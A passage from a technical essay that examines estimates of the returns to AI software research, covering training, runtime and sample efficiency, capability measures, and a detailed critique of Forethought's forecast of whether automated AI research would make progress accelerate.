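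With Cobb-Douglas weights, a constant number of experiments leads to the opposite conclusion about automation. Staff would have been the only input that grew, so all the progress would be due to them, and the labour-only return would equal the labour growth ratio of 1.29 whatever the labour share. The argument that computing will stop a runaway therefore depends on σ being below 1 as well as on the assumption that only near-frontier experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on σ inconclusive.

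### Cheaper experiments and smaller runs

The calculations so far hold the supply of experiments fixed along with the stock of computers. Better software could make each experiment cheaper. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in A lets the same computers run e per cent more experiments. With Cobb-Douglas weights, progress then accelerates if

composite return × [s + e(1 − s)] > 1.

With Ho and Whitfill's figures, the left side is 0.32 when e is 0, 0.64 when e is 0.5 and 0.96 when e is 1. When e is 1, labour and experiments grow together, so the composite return is the relevant one and σ no longer matters. If σ and e are both below 1, the supply of experiments eventually limits the rate of progress, and progress keeps accelerating only if the composite return exceeds 1/e.

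Whether e is above zero depends on how companies use their efficiency gains. In the version with near-frontier experiments, greater efficiency does not help, because it improves research runs and training runs equally. A company that uses the gains to train more capable models has to test ideas on more capable models too, so the number of tests it can run stays the same. If it instead stopped making its best model more capable for a while, each full-scale test would need less computing as efficiency rose. The company could then run more tests, but its automated researchers would become cheaper without becoming more capable.

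Companies could also learn more from small runs, which would raise x. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant x, however large, affects neither their estimate of σ nor their conditions. An x that keeps rising, however, would have the same effect as a growing supply of experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and could plausibly learn to do it better. But they also note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings relatively small gains at low training compute and large ones at high compute, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models would have underestimated it.

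Labour can also replace computing more directly. With more researchers, a lab could design experiments more carefully and discard weak ideas before testing them. Chan and colleagues add that some algorithmic progress needs no experiments. These possibilities would raise σ, but nobody has measured by how much.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out whether labour and computing are complements or substitutes by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. If a manager answered 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times as much, labour and computing would be complements, because the two separate gains multiply to only 1.8, less than the gain from doubling both. If the separate gains multiplied to more than 2, the two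 inputs would be substitutes.

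## Training, runtime and data efficiency as different outputs

Estimating a return requires measuring the output as well as the input. The same research effort can improve software in several ways at once, and each kind of improvement has its own r. For example, a company might learn to train a model with a third of the computing, while each copy still takes as much computing to run as before.

### Three efficiencies of one model

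Training efficiency concerns the computing used to train a model, and runtime efficiency concerns the computing used to run it. A third measure, *sample efficiency*, is the inverse of the amount of data needed to reach a given performance, whether the data are pictures, text or attempts at a game.

For language models, a common approximation links the three. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use it in this form:

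training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from and produces. The computing needed to produce each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but it does not depend on how much text the model learned from.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. The table shows three hypothetical ways to reach the same performance and gives each efficiency relative to the original model.

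| Change | Training efficiency | Runtime efficiency | Sample efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With cleaner text, 100 billion tokens are enough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| With a better design, 5 billion parameters are enough | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A 5-billion-parameter model of the old design learns from 600 billion tokens | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

If research effort doubled while researchers worked out how to clean the text, r is 1 for training and sample efficiency and 0 for runtime efficiency. The change in the last row requires no discovery. A company that expects to run a model very often may spend more on training to make each use cheaper.

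Real progress may resemble the first row. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the training efficiency of language models roughly triples each year, and attributed most of the gain to better use of data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Ho, calls this split weak evidence, because small changes to the statistical fit sometimes reversed it. If the split is right, runtime efficiency may have grown much more slowly. Suppose better use of data multiplies training efficiency by 2.5 each year and smaller models multiply it by 1.2. If research effort also triples each year, r is 1 for training efficiency and 0.17 for runtime efficiency.

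### What the software estimates measured

The software returns that Erdil and colleagues published do not share one kind of efficiency.

| Field | Efficiency measured | What a doubling means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | Training | Half the computing trains an equally accurate model |
| Reinforcement learning | Sample | Half the attempts lead to equal performance |
| SAT solvers and linear programming | Runtime | The solver needs half the time for the same problems |
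| Chess engine | Runtime, as a compute equivalent | The engine plays equally well with half the computing |

The chess figure starts from developers' estimates of how much each update raises the engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Epoch AI converts these estimates into equivalent increases in computing, using data on how the rating rises with extra computing. If doubling the computing added 60 points, for instance, an update worth 15 points would count as a 2^(15/60) = 1.19-fold gain in efficiency.

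Of these outputs, sample efficiency in reinforcement learning is the least closely tied to savings in computing. If a new method needs half as many attempts but three times as much computing for each, sample efficiency doubles and training efficiency falls by a third. The field's return of 1.58 therefore reflects savings in computing only if the computing per attempt stayed the same.

Two measures of training efficiency in the same field can disagree. Erdil and colleagues use a doubling time of 9 months for computer vision. According to Gundlach and colleagues, an earlier study found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark vision model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. With the number of vision authors doubling every 13 months, the ratio of efficiency growth to author growth would be about 0.84 using the AlexNet estimate, instead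 of 1.45 using the 9-month estimate. The AlexNet study measures progress at a fixed, low level of performance that later models far exceeded, and progress may have been faster at higher levels.

### How efficiency becomes researchers

An estimate by Chan and colleagues shows how runtime efficiency translates into a number of automated researchers. They calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty in either direction, if expert-level systems need about as much computing to run as today's models.

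Halving either the compute used per token or the number of tokens needed for a day's work doubles the workforce to 40 million, but halving the compute needed to train the model does not change it.

Some advances raise training efficiency but make models more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Those models also cost substantially more to run. If each task took ten times as many tokens, the same computers could run 2 million AI researchers instead of 20 million, although each might do better work.

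For this reason, Epoch AI warns that the r = 1 line on its chart of software returns does not always have its usual meaning. Training efficiency in vision and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning do not directly determine how many AI researchers a company can run. The estimates for the solvers and the chess engine do measure runtime efficiency, but these programs do not carry out the research that improves them. Their returns are relevant to the threshold only if the returns to research on AI systems diminish at a similar rate.

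To apply the threshold to training efficiency, an analyst has to specify how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Let κ be the percentage by which the effective number of AI researchers rises when training efficiency rises by 1 per cent, after subtracting any extra cost of running a larger model. If only training efficiency improves and AI does all the research, the condition for acceleration is κ × r > 1.

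Chan and colleagues assume a proportional relationship, which means a κ of 1. They acknowledge that κ could be higher, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. They also say that nobody knows how similar the returns for training and runtime efficiency are.

Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough check. On their measure of capability, built from an index of benchmark scores, a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. Each 1 per cent gain in capability is equivalent to between 0.15 and 0.3 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying these gives a κ between about 1 and 2, so the threshold for r would be between 0.5 and 1. But they warn that the 0.15 to 0.3 range is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models. The 6.5 figure also depends on the assumption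 that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute.

### The boundary of software

Estimates of training efficiency differ in how much of a model's training they cover. Some include only pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Others also try to include post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason. The next table shows how much this matters. It holds the growth of research effort at threefold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, so r is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain, divided by ln 3.

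| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, latest version | Pretraining at the scale of notable 2023 models | 2.1-fold | 0.68 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
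| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Whole training process | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Whole training process | 10-fold | 2.10 |

Several of these rates are less certain than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues reported that the computing needed halves about every eight months, which is 2.83-fold a year and gives an r of 0.95. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same study as finding a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. That gain averages 2.5-fold a year over the 11 years, which gives an r of 0.83.

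Cunningham and colleagues give a figure of 3.5-fold for the study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and describe it as covering the whole process. Epoch AI lists the same study at 3-fold and describes it as mostly about pretraining, which would put its r at 1.

The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess. His 80 per cent interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, so r could be anywhere from 0.63 to 3.56. He expects replacing the older threefold rate with his tenfold rate to raise estimates of r "several-fold". If research effort is unchanged, they rise by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1.

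All of the observational rates may also have a bias that Parker Whitfill pointed out, because they assume that software is equally good at every company at a given time. If the companies with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, the estimates can be too high or too low. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as low as one ninth of the rate he and his colleagues published.

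If the output includes gains from better data and post-training, the input must also include the people who produce them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and the data supplier Surge AI has had revenue of more than $1 billion. Suppose effort on the whole process grew sixfold a year, while effort on pretraining alone doubled. Then r would be ln 10/ln 6, or 1.29, for the whole process and ln 3/ln 2, or 1.58, for pretraining. The whole process has the higher return in the table only because every row uses the same growth of effort.

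Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, raises a similar problem. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in training efficiency if the analyst ignores the compute used to train BERT, and no gain if the analyst includes it. Distillation also does not let a developer train a model better than its existing best, so it helps the feedback loop mainly by lowering the cost of running models.

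For runtime efficiency, most of the evidence comes from prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites a study led by Hans Gundlach that put the yearly gain from better algorithms at about threefold. The study used only openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. With research effort tripling each year, this gain implies an r of 1. Chan and colleagues cite price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for a given level of ability. These would imply an r between 2 and 6.2, but part of the fall came from cheaper hardware.

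### Gains that depend on scale

Most estimates of training efficiency assume that an improvement cuts the computing needed by the same proportion whether the model is small or large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an example of a method that instead cuts it by a factor of 2 for a model trained with 10^15 operations and by a factor of 1,000 for one trained with 10^25. The measured efficiency gain from such a method depends on the model size the analyst chooses.

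Gundlach and colleagues tested whether language models behave like this. They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computing it then needed to reach a fixed performance. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold, well below the 21.7-fold product of the separate gains. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time brings the total to about 76-fold. Over 11 years, that is 1.5-fold a year, the small-scale rate in the table.

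They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. After subtracting 1.9, which they take to be the lowest possible loss, they fitted this law:

remaining loss = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To reduce the remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5, an LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98, times as much compute. The transformer needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27, times as much. The transformer's advantage should therefore grow 3.6-fold. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Undoing the main refinements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed its exponent.

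A second gain that depends on scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Researchers first followed a rule published in 2020 that favoured large models. They then adopted the 2022 Chinchilla rule, which increases parameters and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas rather than measuring it in an experiment.

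At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352-fold from the switch to the transformer, 3.7-fold from the new rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, they come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the total, measured in logarithms.

The result also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that differ only in training compute. As that compute grows, the transformers' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs trained to the same performance, but stays at twice that of slightly simpler transformers. With research effort tripling each year, r is 0.44 in the first comparison and 0 in the second.

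After 2017, companies gained more from the transformer each year because they trained larger models, even if they discovered nothing new. This is a problem for forecasts that hold the stock of computers fixed, because a company with constant training compute would have received the gain only once. An estimate of r that attributes all the later growth to research is too high for such a company.

The size of the overestimate is uncertain because the experiments were tiny. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which corresponds to an r between 0.51 and 0.87. An earlier version of their study gave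 a total above 20,000-fold, which may explain why the rate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is higher than the rate in the latest version.

Scale dependence also cannot explain all recent progress. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data the more likely cause. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or post-training, and the latest innovations they cover are from 2023.

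Methods that work best at large scale may have dominated in the past partly because researchers were looking for them. The training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a method that improved with scale became more valuable every year. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have looked harder for methods that work at a fixed scale, and found more of them. The historical record would then understate what automated researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of computers. Cunningham and colleagues list this kind of response to incentives, which economists call directed technical change, among the things they still want to add to their model.

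The argument does not apply to a method that halves training costs at every scale, which would have been valuable all along. Ho suspects that such large gains are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. Nobody has yet observed a long period of AI research with constant computing power, so the historical data cannot show how far researchers would adapt.

### Separate returns for training and running

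An analyst could not simply average the returns to training and runtime efficiency, even if both estimates were reliable. Runtime gains make it possible to run more AI researchers, and training gains produce more capable ones. All of these researchers work on both kinds of efficiency, so the two feedback loops reinforce each other.

Cunningham and colleagues use a general test for such cases, which Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues derived in 2026. The test uses a matrix showing how each quantity affects the improvement of every other. For training and runtime efficiency, the matrix is two by two. If AI does all the research, its researchers are split between the two tasks in constant proportions, and experiments need no extra computing, each cell gives the percentage change in dA/dt, the absolute improvement per unit of time.

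| | 1% more training efficiency | 1% more runtime efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in training efficiency | 1 − β_train + κλ_train | λ_train |
| Improvement in runtime efficiency | κλ_run | 1 − β_run + λ_run |

Progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, a number that measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds 1. To find the threshold, we subtract 1 from each of the two diagonal cells and set the determinant to zero:

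(κλ_train − β_train)(λ_run − β_run) − κλ_train λ_run = 0

Multiplying this out and dividing by β_train β_run, with both positive, gives 1 − κ r_train − r_run = 0. Progress therefore accelerates if

r_run + κ r_train > 1.

In the long run, 1 per cent more research raises runtime efficiency by r_run per cent and training efficiency by r_train per cent. The effective workforce then grows by r_run + κ r_train per cent, and the loop sustains itself if this is more than the original 1 per cent.

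Suppose κ is 0.5 and r is 0.9 for runtime efficiency and 0.7 for training efficiency. The sum is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.25, so progress accelerates although both returns are below 1. If r is instead 0.3 for runtime efficiency and 1.3 for training efficiency, the average return is still 0.8, but the sum is 0.95 and progress slows.

If both efficiencies triple each year, as reported, and research effort also triples, each return would be 1. With κ at 1, the two returns sum to 2, far above the threshold, while their average is exactly 1. But if experiments also need computing, and the stock of computers is fixed, the sum must be multiplied by the labour share. Ho and Whitfill used a labour share of one third for OpenAI, which would reduce the sum to about 0.67.

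## Measuring output as efficiency or as capability

Efficiency can be measured by the computing it saves, but capability has no natural unit that defines what it means for a model to become twice as capable. Chess engines have ratings, language models have benchmark scores, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. The designers of each scale chose how to number it, and the estimated return to research depends on that choice.

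### Powers, logarithms and exponentials

Suppose one analyst records a technology as A and another records it as B = A^m. Substituting A = B^(1/m) into the Jones law gives

(1/B)(dB/dt) = mθ B^(−β/m) I^λ.

The second analyst finds the same λ as the first, but β is divided by m, so r is multiplied by m. For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, r is 0.625. Squaring the output (m = 2) lowers β to 0.4 and raises r from below 1 to 1.25, even though the technology's history is the same.

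Other scales are not simply powers of one another. Erdil and colleagues offer a criterion for choosing among a measured series X, its logarithm and its exponential. The Jones law suits a series if exponential growth in research input eventually makes the series grow exponentially too. In the table, research input doubles every year.

| X in four successive years | Series that grows exponentially |
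| --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 40, 80 | X |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | exp(X) |
| 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000 | log X |

The criterion rules out some scales, such as test scores with a maximum of 100 per cent, which cannot grow exponentially for long. But it does not determine r. If exp(X) grows exponentially, so does exp(X/10), and the return measured on the first scale is ten times the return on the second. To choose between them, an analyst needs to know how a step on the scale converts into another unit, such as computing.

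### From chess ratings to computing

In chess, gains in efficiency can be converted into gains in capability, measured in Elo points. The 55 per cent yearly growth in Stockfish's efficiency corresponds to about 79 Elo points a year, if the 55 per cent is a continuous rate. For an engine rated 3,000, that is growth of 2.6 per cent, and dividing it by the 23 per cent growth in tests gives a return of 0.11. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions the same. However, every percentage increase would change, and the return would fall to 0.09.

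Erdil and colleagues avoid this by converting a rating gain of ΔE points into an efficiency factor:

efficiency factor = exp(ΔE/142.987).

If a new version is 50 points stronger, its efficiency is higher by a factor of exp(50/142.987), or 1.42. It should therefore need about 70 per cent of the computing to play as well as the old version. Another 50 points would multiply efficiency by 1.42 again, for a total of 2.01. Doubling efficiency is worth about 99 points.

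An error in the constant 142.987 has the same effect as raising A to a power. If the true constant were half as large, every rating gain would represent twice as much growth in efficiency, and the fitted r would be 1.65 instead of 0.825. r would be 1 if the constant were 118, which means that doubling the computing adds 82 points instead of 99. The standard error of 0.15 that Erdil and colleagues report for r does not account for error in the constant.

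A single constant is also accurate only if extra computing adds as many points to a strong engine as to a weak one. If strong engines gain less, the formula understates recent progress, because each point gained recently represents a larger saving in computing than the formula gives.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks, is the nearest thing to a chess rating for AI models in general. Cunningham and colleagues found that models' index scores rise by about 6.5 points for each e-fold (2.72-fold) increase in training compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15.

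The relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many tenfold increases in compute. Exponential growth in compute thus produces linear growth in the index, so by the criterion above, the exponential of the index is a suitable measure of output, unlike the index itself. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as exp(index), so the slope of this line gives their 6.5 per cent gain in capability for each 1 per cent gain in training efficiency.

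A return of 1 in units of training efficiency becomes 6.5 in these units. The same return would be 4.5 if we defined capability as 2^index, or 1.5 if we used 10^(index/10). An analyst who ignored the criterion and used percentage changes in the index itself would get 0.04 for a model that scores 150, and less for a higher-scoring model.

The returns of 1 and 6.5 both correctly describe the same long-run effect of 1 per cent more research. Only the return of 1 can be compared with the usual threshold of 1, and that comparison is valid only if the AI workforce grows in proportion to training efficiency. Comparing 6.5 with the threshold means assuming that a model scoring one index point higher does as much research as 2.72 copies of the old one.

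METR's measure has the same problem, although it looks safer because hours are a familiar unit. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily worth twice as many researchers.

### A threshold that holds in any unit

If AI does all the research and its effective labour is kA^κ instead of kA, the Jones law becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (kA^κ)^λ = θ k^λ A^(κλ−β).

The growth rate rises with A if κλ exceeds β. Dividing by β gives the condition used earlier for training efficiency:

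κ × r > 1.

Whether this condition holds does not depend on which power of A we use to measure output. If we record output as B = A^m, r becomes m × r. Labour becomes kB^(κ/m), so κ becomes κ/m, and m cancels from the product. Cunningham and colleagues likewise say that their figure of 6.5 depends on how they define capability, but that its product with the response of research effort does not.

Suppose r is 1 in units of training efficiency and each index point is worth 10 per cent more AI researchers, measured as a continuous rate.

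| Output measured as | r | κ | κ × r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training efficiency | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10^(index/10) | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 2^index | 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| exp(index) | 6.5 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Progress slows in all four rows, although r is above 1 in three of them. It would accelerate if each point were worth more than about 15 per cent.

The condition concerns the growth rate of efficiency. The growth rate of capability rises by the same proportion only if each gain in efficiency keeps adding the same amount to capability. Suppose that a doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 10 per cent but, because models are nearing some ceiling, lowers the effect of efficiency on capability by 15 per cent. The growth rate of capability is then multiplied by 1.10 × 0.85, or 0.935, so it falls even though efficiency is growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues add a term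 to their condition for this effect. Their best guess is that the term is close to zero, because the line relating the index to compute has been nearly straight, but they warn that this evidence depends on the assumption that algorithms help equally at every scale.

### What a smarter model is worth

κ measures how many extra researchers a better model is worth. Suppose a company doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a better model on the same computers. If 100 copies of the new model do as much research as 200 copies of the old one, and each copy costs the same to run, κ is 1. If they do as much as 400, κ is 2. If each new copy also costs twice as much to run, the company can afford only half as many, and κ falls from 2 to 1.

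Measuring κ requires comparing how much research successive models do, and hardly anyone has made that comparison. Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. But such surveys measure the benefit of having AI at all, while κ depends on the benefit of having a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity.

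Cunningham and colleagues believe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If so, κ has been rising, and a value measured in a single trial on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

κ also depends on particular abilities that a general index may track badly. Models could improve quickly at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at choosing research questions. If code were what mattered for AI research, a rise in the general index would understate the gain in research ability. If choosing questions were the bottleneck, the index could overstate it.

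### Forethought's estimate of 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, builds κ into the unit of output. In its model, software doubles when it improves enough to speed up AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This makes κ equal to 1 by definition, so r can be compared with 1. But nobody has kept a historical record of software in this unit, so data on efficiency must be converted into it.

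Forethought tries to estimate the return at the moment when AI takes over all research at an AI company while the stock of computers stays fixed. It imagines 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. It starts from the return of about 1.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

| Adjustment | Calculation | r afterwards |
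| --- | --- | --- |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 1.4 × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 2.8 × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | Reduced by judgement | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers | 3 × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.7 − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the first row is an estimate of κ. Forethought asks how many doublings in the number of copies would be as useful as doubling the effective compute used to train the model (training compute multiplied by training efficiency). Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2.

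This step squares the measure of output. Forethought assumes that training efficiency, including post-training, has recently doubled every 6 months, and that software, measured in Forethought's own unit, has doubled every 3 months. A fourfold yearly gain in training efficiency therefore counts as a sixteenfold gain in software. Halving the final 1.2 to 0.6 makes it comparable with returns for training efficiency.

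The increase for post-training is mostly a guess. Fine-tuning, better prompts and the programs built around a model can improve what it does, but such gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Davidson put the factor between 1 and 2 in an earlier version of the estimate, which he posted online.

The reduction for experiments adjusts r for the difference between labour-only returns and returns to all inputs. Elsewhere in the model, Forethought gives labour a share of one half. With that share, the reduction would be at least half if the supply of useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, and zero if the supply had stayed constant. Forethought uses an intermediate reduction of a quarter.

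### Replacing 9 months with 16

The fourth adjustment allows for gains that depend on scale. In the past, researchers could look for new easy improvements each time they got much larger machines. They could not do this with a fixed stock of computers. Davidson lowered r from 3 to about 1.7 for this reason in the earlier online version, and Forethought repeats the calculation.

Two measurements of progress in image recognition give different doubling times. The vision estimate of r uses a doubling time of 9 months, which comes from a statistical model of how performance depends on resources. The model averages progress over systems of different sizes. OpenAI instead tracked how much computing it took to reach a fixed level of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Since r equals the doubling time of research input divided by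 that of output, replacing 9 months with 16 multiplies r by 9/16.

The replacement is a rough way to isolate the effect of scale. The two measurements also differ in method and in the years they cover. Erdil and colleagues consider neither method completely satisfactory. The OpenAI figure measures how much less compute researchers needed to reproduce an old level of performance, but a company in Forethought's scenario wants better performance from the same computers. These two kinds of progress may happen at different rates.

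### A forecast for around 2030

For the last adjustment, Forethought assumes that software could become about ten orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching a limit. It assumes r falls linearly from 1.7 to zero over that range, so each order of magnitude lowers r by 0.17. At one order of magnitude every two years, software would become about three orders of magnitude more efficient by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5.

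Davidson's earlier version reached the same reduction of 0.5 differently. It allowed for six orders of magnitude by 2030, which gave a reduction of 1.02, and then cut this to about 0.5 by judgement. With the full 1.02, the median would have been about 0.7.

Forethought then takes a range from 0.4 (a third of 1.2) to 3.6 (three times 1.2) and treats equal proportional steps within it as equally likely. This gives a probability of about 58 per cent that r exceeds 1. The model sets the immediate response to extra research labour at 0.3, so doubling the labour makes progress 23 per cent faster at first. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Each doubling takes 37 per cent longer than the last if r is 0.4, and 14 per cent less time if r is 3.6.

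Even in the central case, progress accelerates only until software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, measured in orders of magnitude. By then r, which falls as software improves, has dropped from 1.2 to 1, and progress slows from that point on.

Only the 1.4 at the start of the calculation is an estimate from past research. The 1.2 is a forecast of the return in about 2030, under conditions that no AI company has yet experienced and in a unit that nobody has measured directly. Because the 1.2 is derived from the computer vision estimate, it does not independently support that estimate.

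The next table changes one step at a time, keeping the others as Forethought has them.

| Change | Median r |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 1.2 |
| κ of 1.7, from the machine-learning experiments | 1.0 |
| κ of 2.5, from the studies of human productivity | 1.5 |
| No gain from post-training | 0.8 |
| Doubling time of 9 months instead of 16 | 2.1 |
| Limits 5 orders of magnitude away instead of 10 | 0.7 |
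| Limits 20 orders of magnitude away instead of 10 | 1.5 |

Several of these changes are enough to move the median to 1 or below. Forethought's wide range partly allows for this. If each of the five adjustments is probably right to within a factor of 1.5, and their errors are independent, combining them with the uncertainty in the vision estimate gives a range of nearly threefold in either direction. The range is too narrow if any adjustment is much less certain than that, as the one for κ may be.

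### Leaving capability out

Forethought also makes an estimate that avoids κ by counting only runtime efficiency. Under the Chinchilla rule, a fourfold gain in training efficiency yields a twofold to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency, which lowers the starting value from 1.4 to about 1. Forethought then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to include other techniques that cut running costs, such as distillation, storing numbers less precisely and sending easy tasks to smaller models. It concludes that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in capability.

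That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because this version leaves out all three of the later reductions. Fixed computing for experiments and fixed hardware would lower r here too. Multiplying by the main estimate's factors for these, 3/4 and 9/16, reduces the range from 1–2 to 0.42–0.84, before any allowance for software nearing its limits. Post-training may depend less on experiments, so the factor of 3/4 could be too severe, but 9/16 alone gives 0.56–1.13.

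### Objections and Davidson's replies

When Davidson presented the forecast online, one reader objected that the model was much more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. Forethought had guessed, for instance, that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the figure could not be 300 or 3 million, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

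Davidson replied that the model takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Writing the calculation down lets other people substitute their own numbers. He agreed that the distance to the limits of software was especially speculative and that a much wider range would be reasonable. That distance affects r as well as how long progress could continue, because the last adjustment depends on it.

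He is right to defend the explicit model, since without it nobody could see that halving the distance to the limits brings r down to 0.7. The reader's complaint still applies to the result, which is calculated precisely but from guessed inputs.

Another reader doubted that extra copies could stand in for greater ability, because a superintelligent researcher might make discoveries in a month that no number of people working in parallel could match. Davidson answered that the model only requires comparisons between researchers of slightly different ability. For example, a modest rise in researchers' ability might be equivalent to tripling their number and make progress 1.5 times as fast. Under the model's assumption that each further rise of the same size has the same effect, ten such rises make one researcher equivalent to 59,000 ordinary ones and progress 58 times as fast.

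Davidson conceded that 59,000 ordinary researchers would not achieve this. He thinks the model unrealistically assumes that researchers' ability is interchangeable with their number and that adding researchers never stops helping, and he hopes the two errors roughly cancel. They do cancel if each rise in ability keeps speeding up research by the same proportion, but the evidence for this comes from people and models within the present range of ability.

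In the same discussion, Davidson checked his κ against a second calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers about the value of top experts. His median figures imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast, but the second calculation gave only 2.2 times. He thought this might mean he had given too much weight to capability, although the second figure may be too low because it assumes that some of the extra compute goes into running more and faster copies. With the model's response of 0.3, a fourfold speed-up corresponds to a κ of 2, and a 2.2-fold speed-up to a κ of about 1.1. Putting 1.1 into Forethought's calculation lowers the median r from 1.2 to 0.7.

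## Putting the published estimates on one footing

To compare the published returns, we have to convert them to the same quantity. The most useful one for judging automated research is the percentage by which better software raises effective research labour in the long run when research labour rises by 1 per cent and the computers stay the same.

This feedback strength is the product of the composite return r, the labour share s and κ, the percentage by which effective research labour rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent:

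feedback strength = r × s × κ.

If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when the feedback strength exceeds 1, which means the composite return must exceed 1/(sκ). This threshold is 3 if the labour share s is one third and κ is 1, but only 1 if the labour share is one half and κ is 2.

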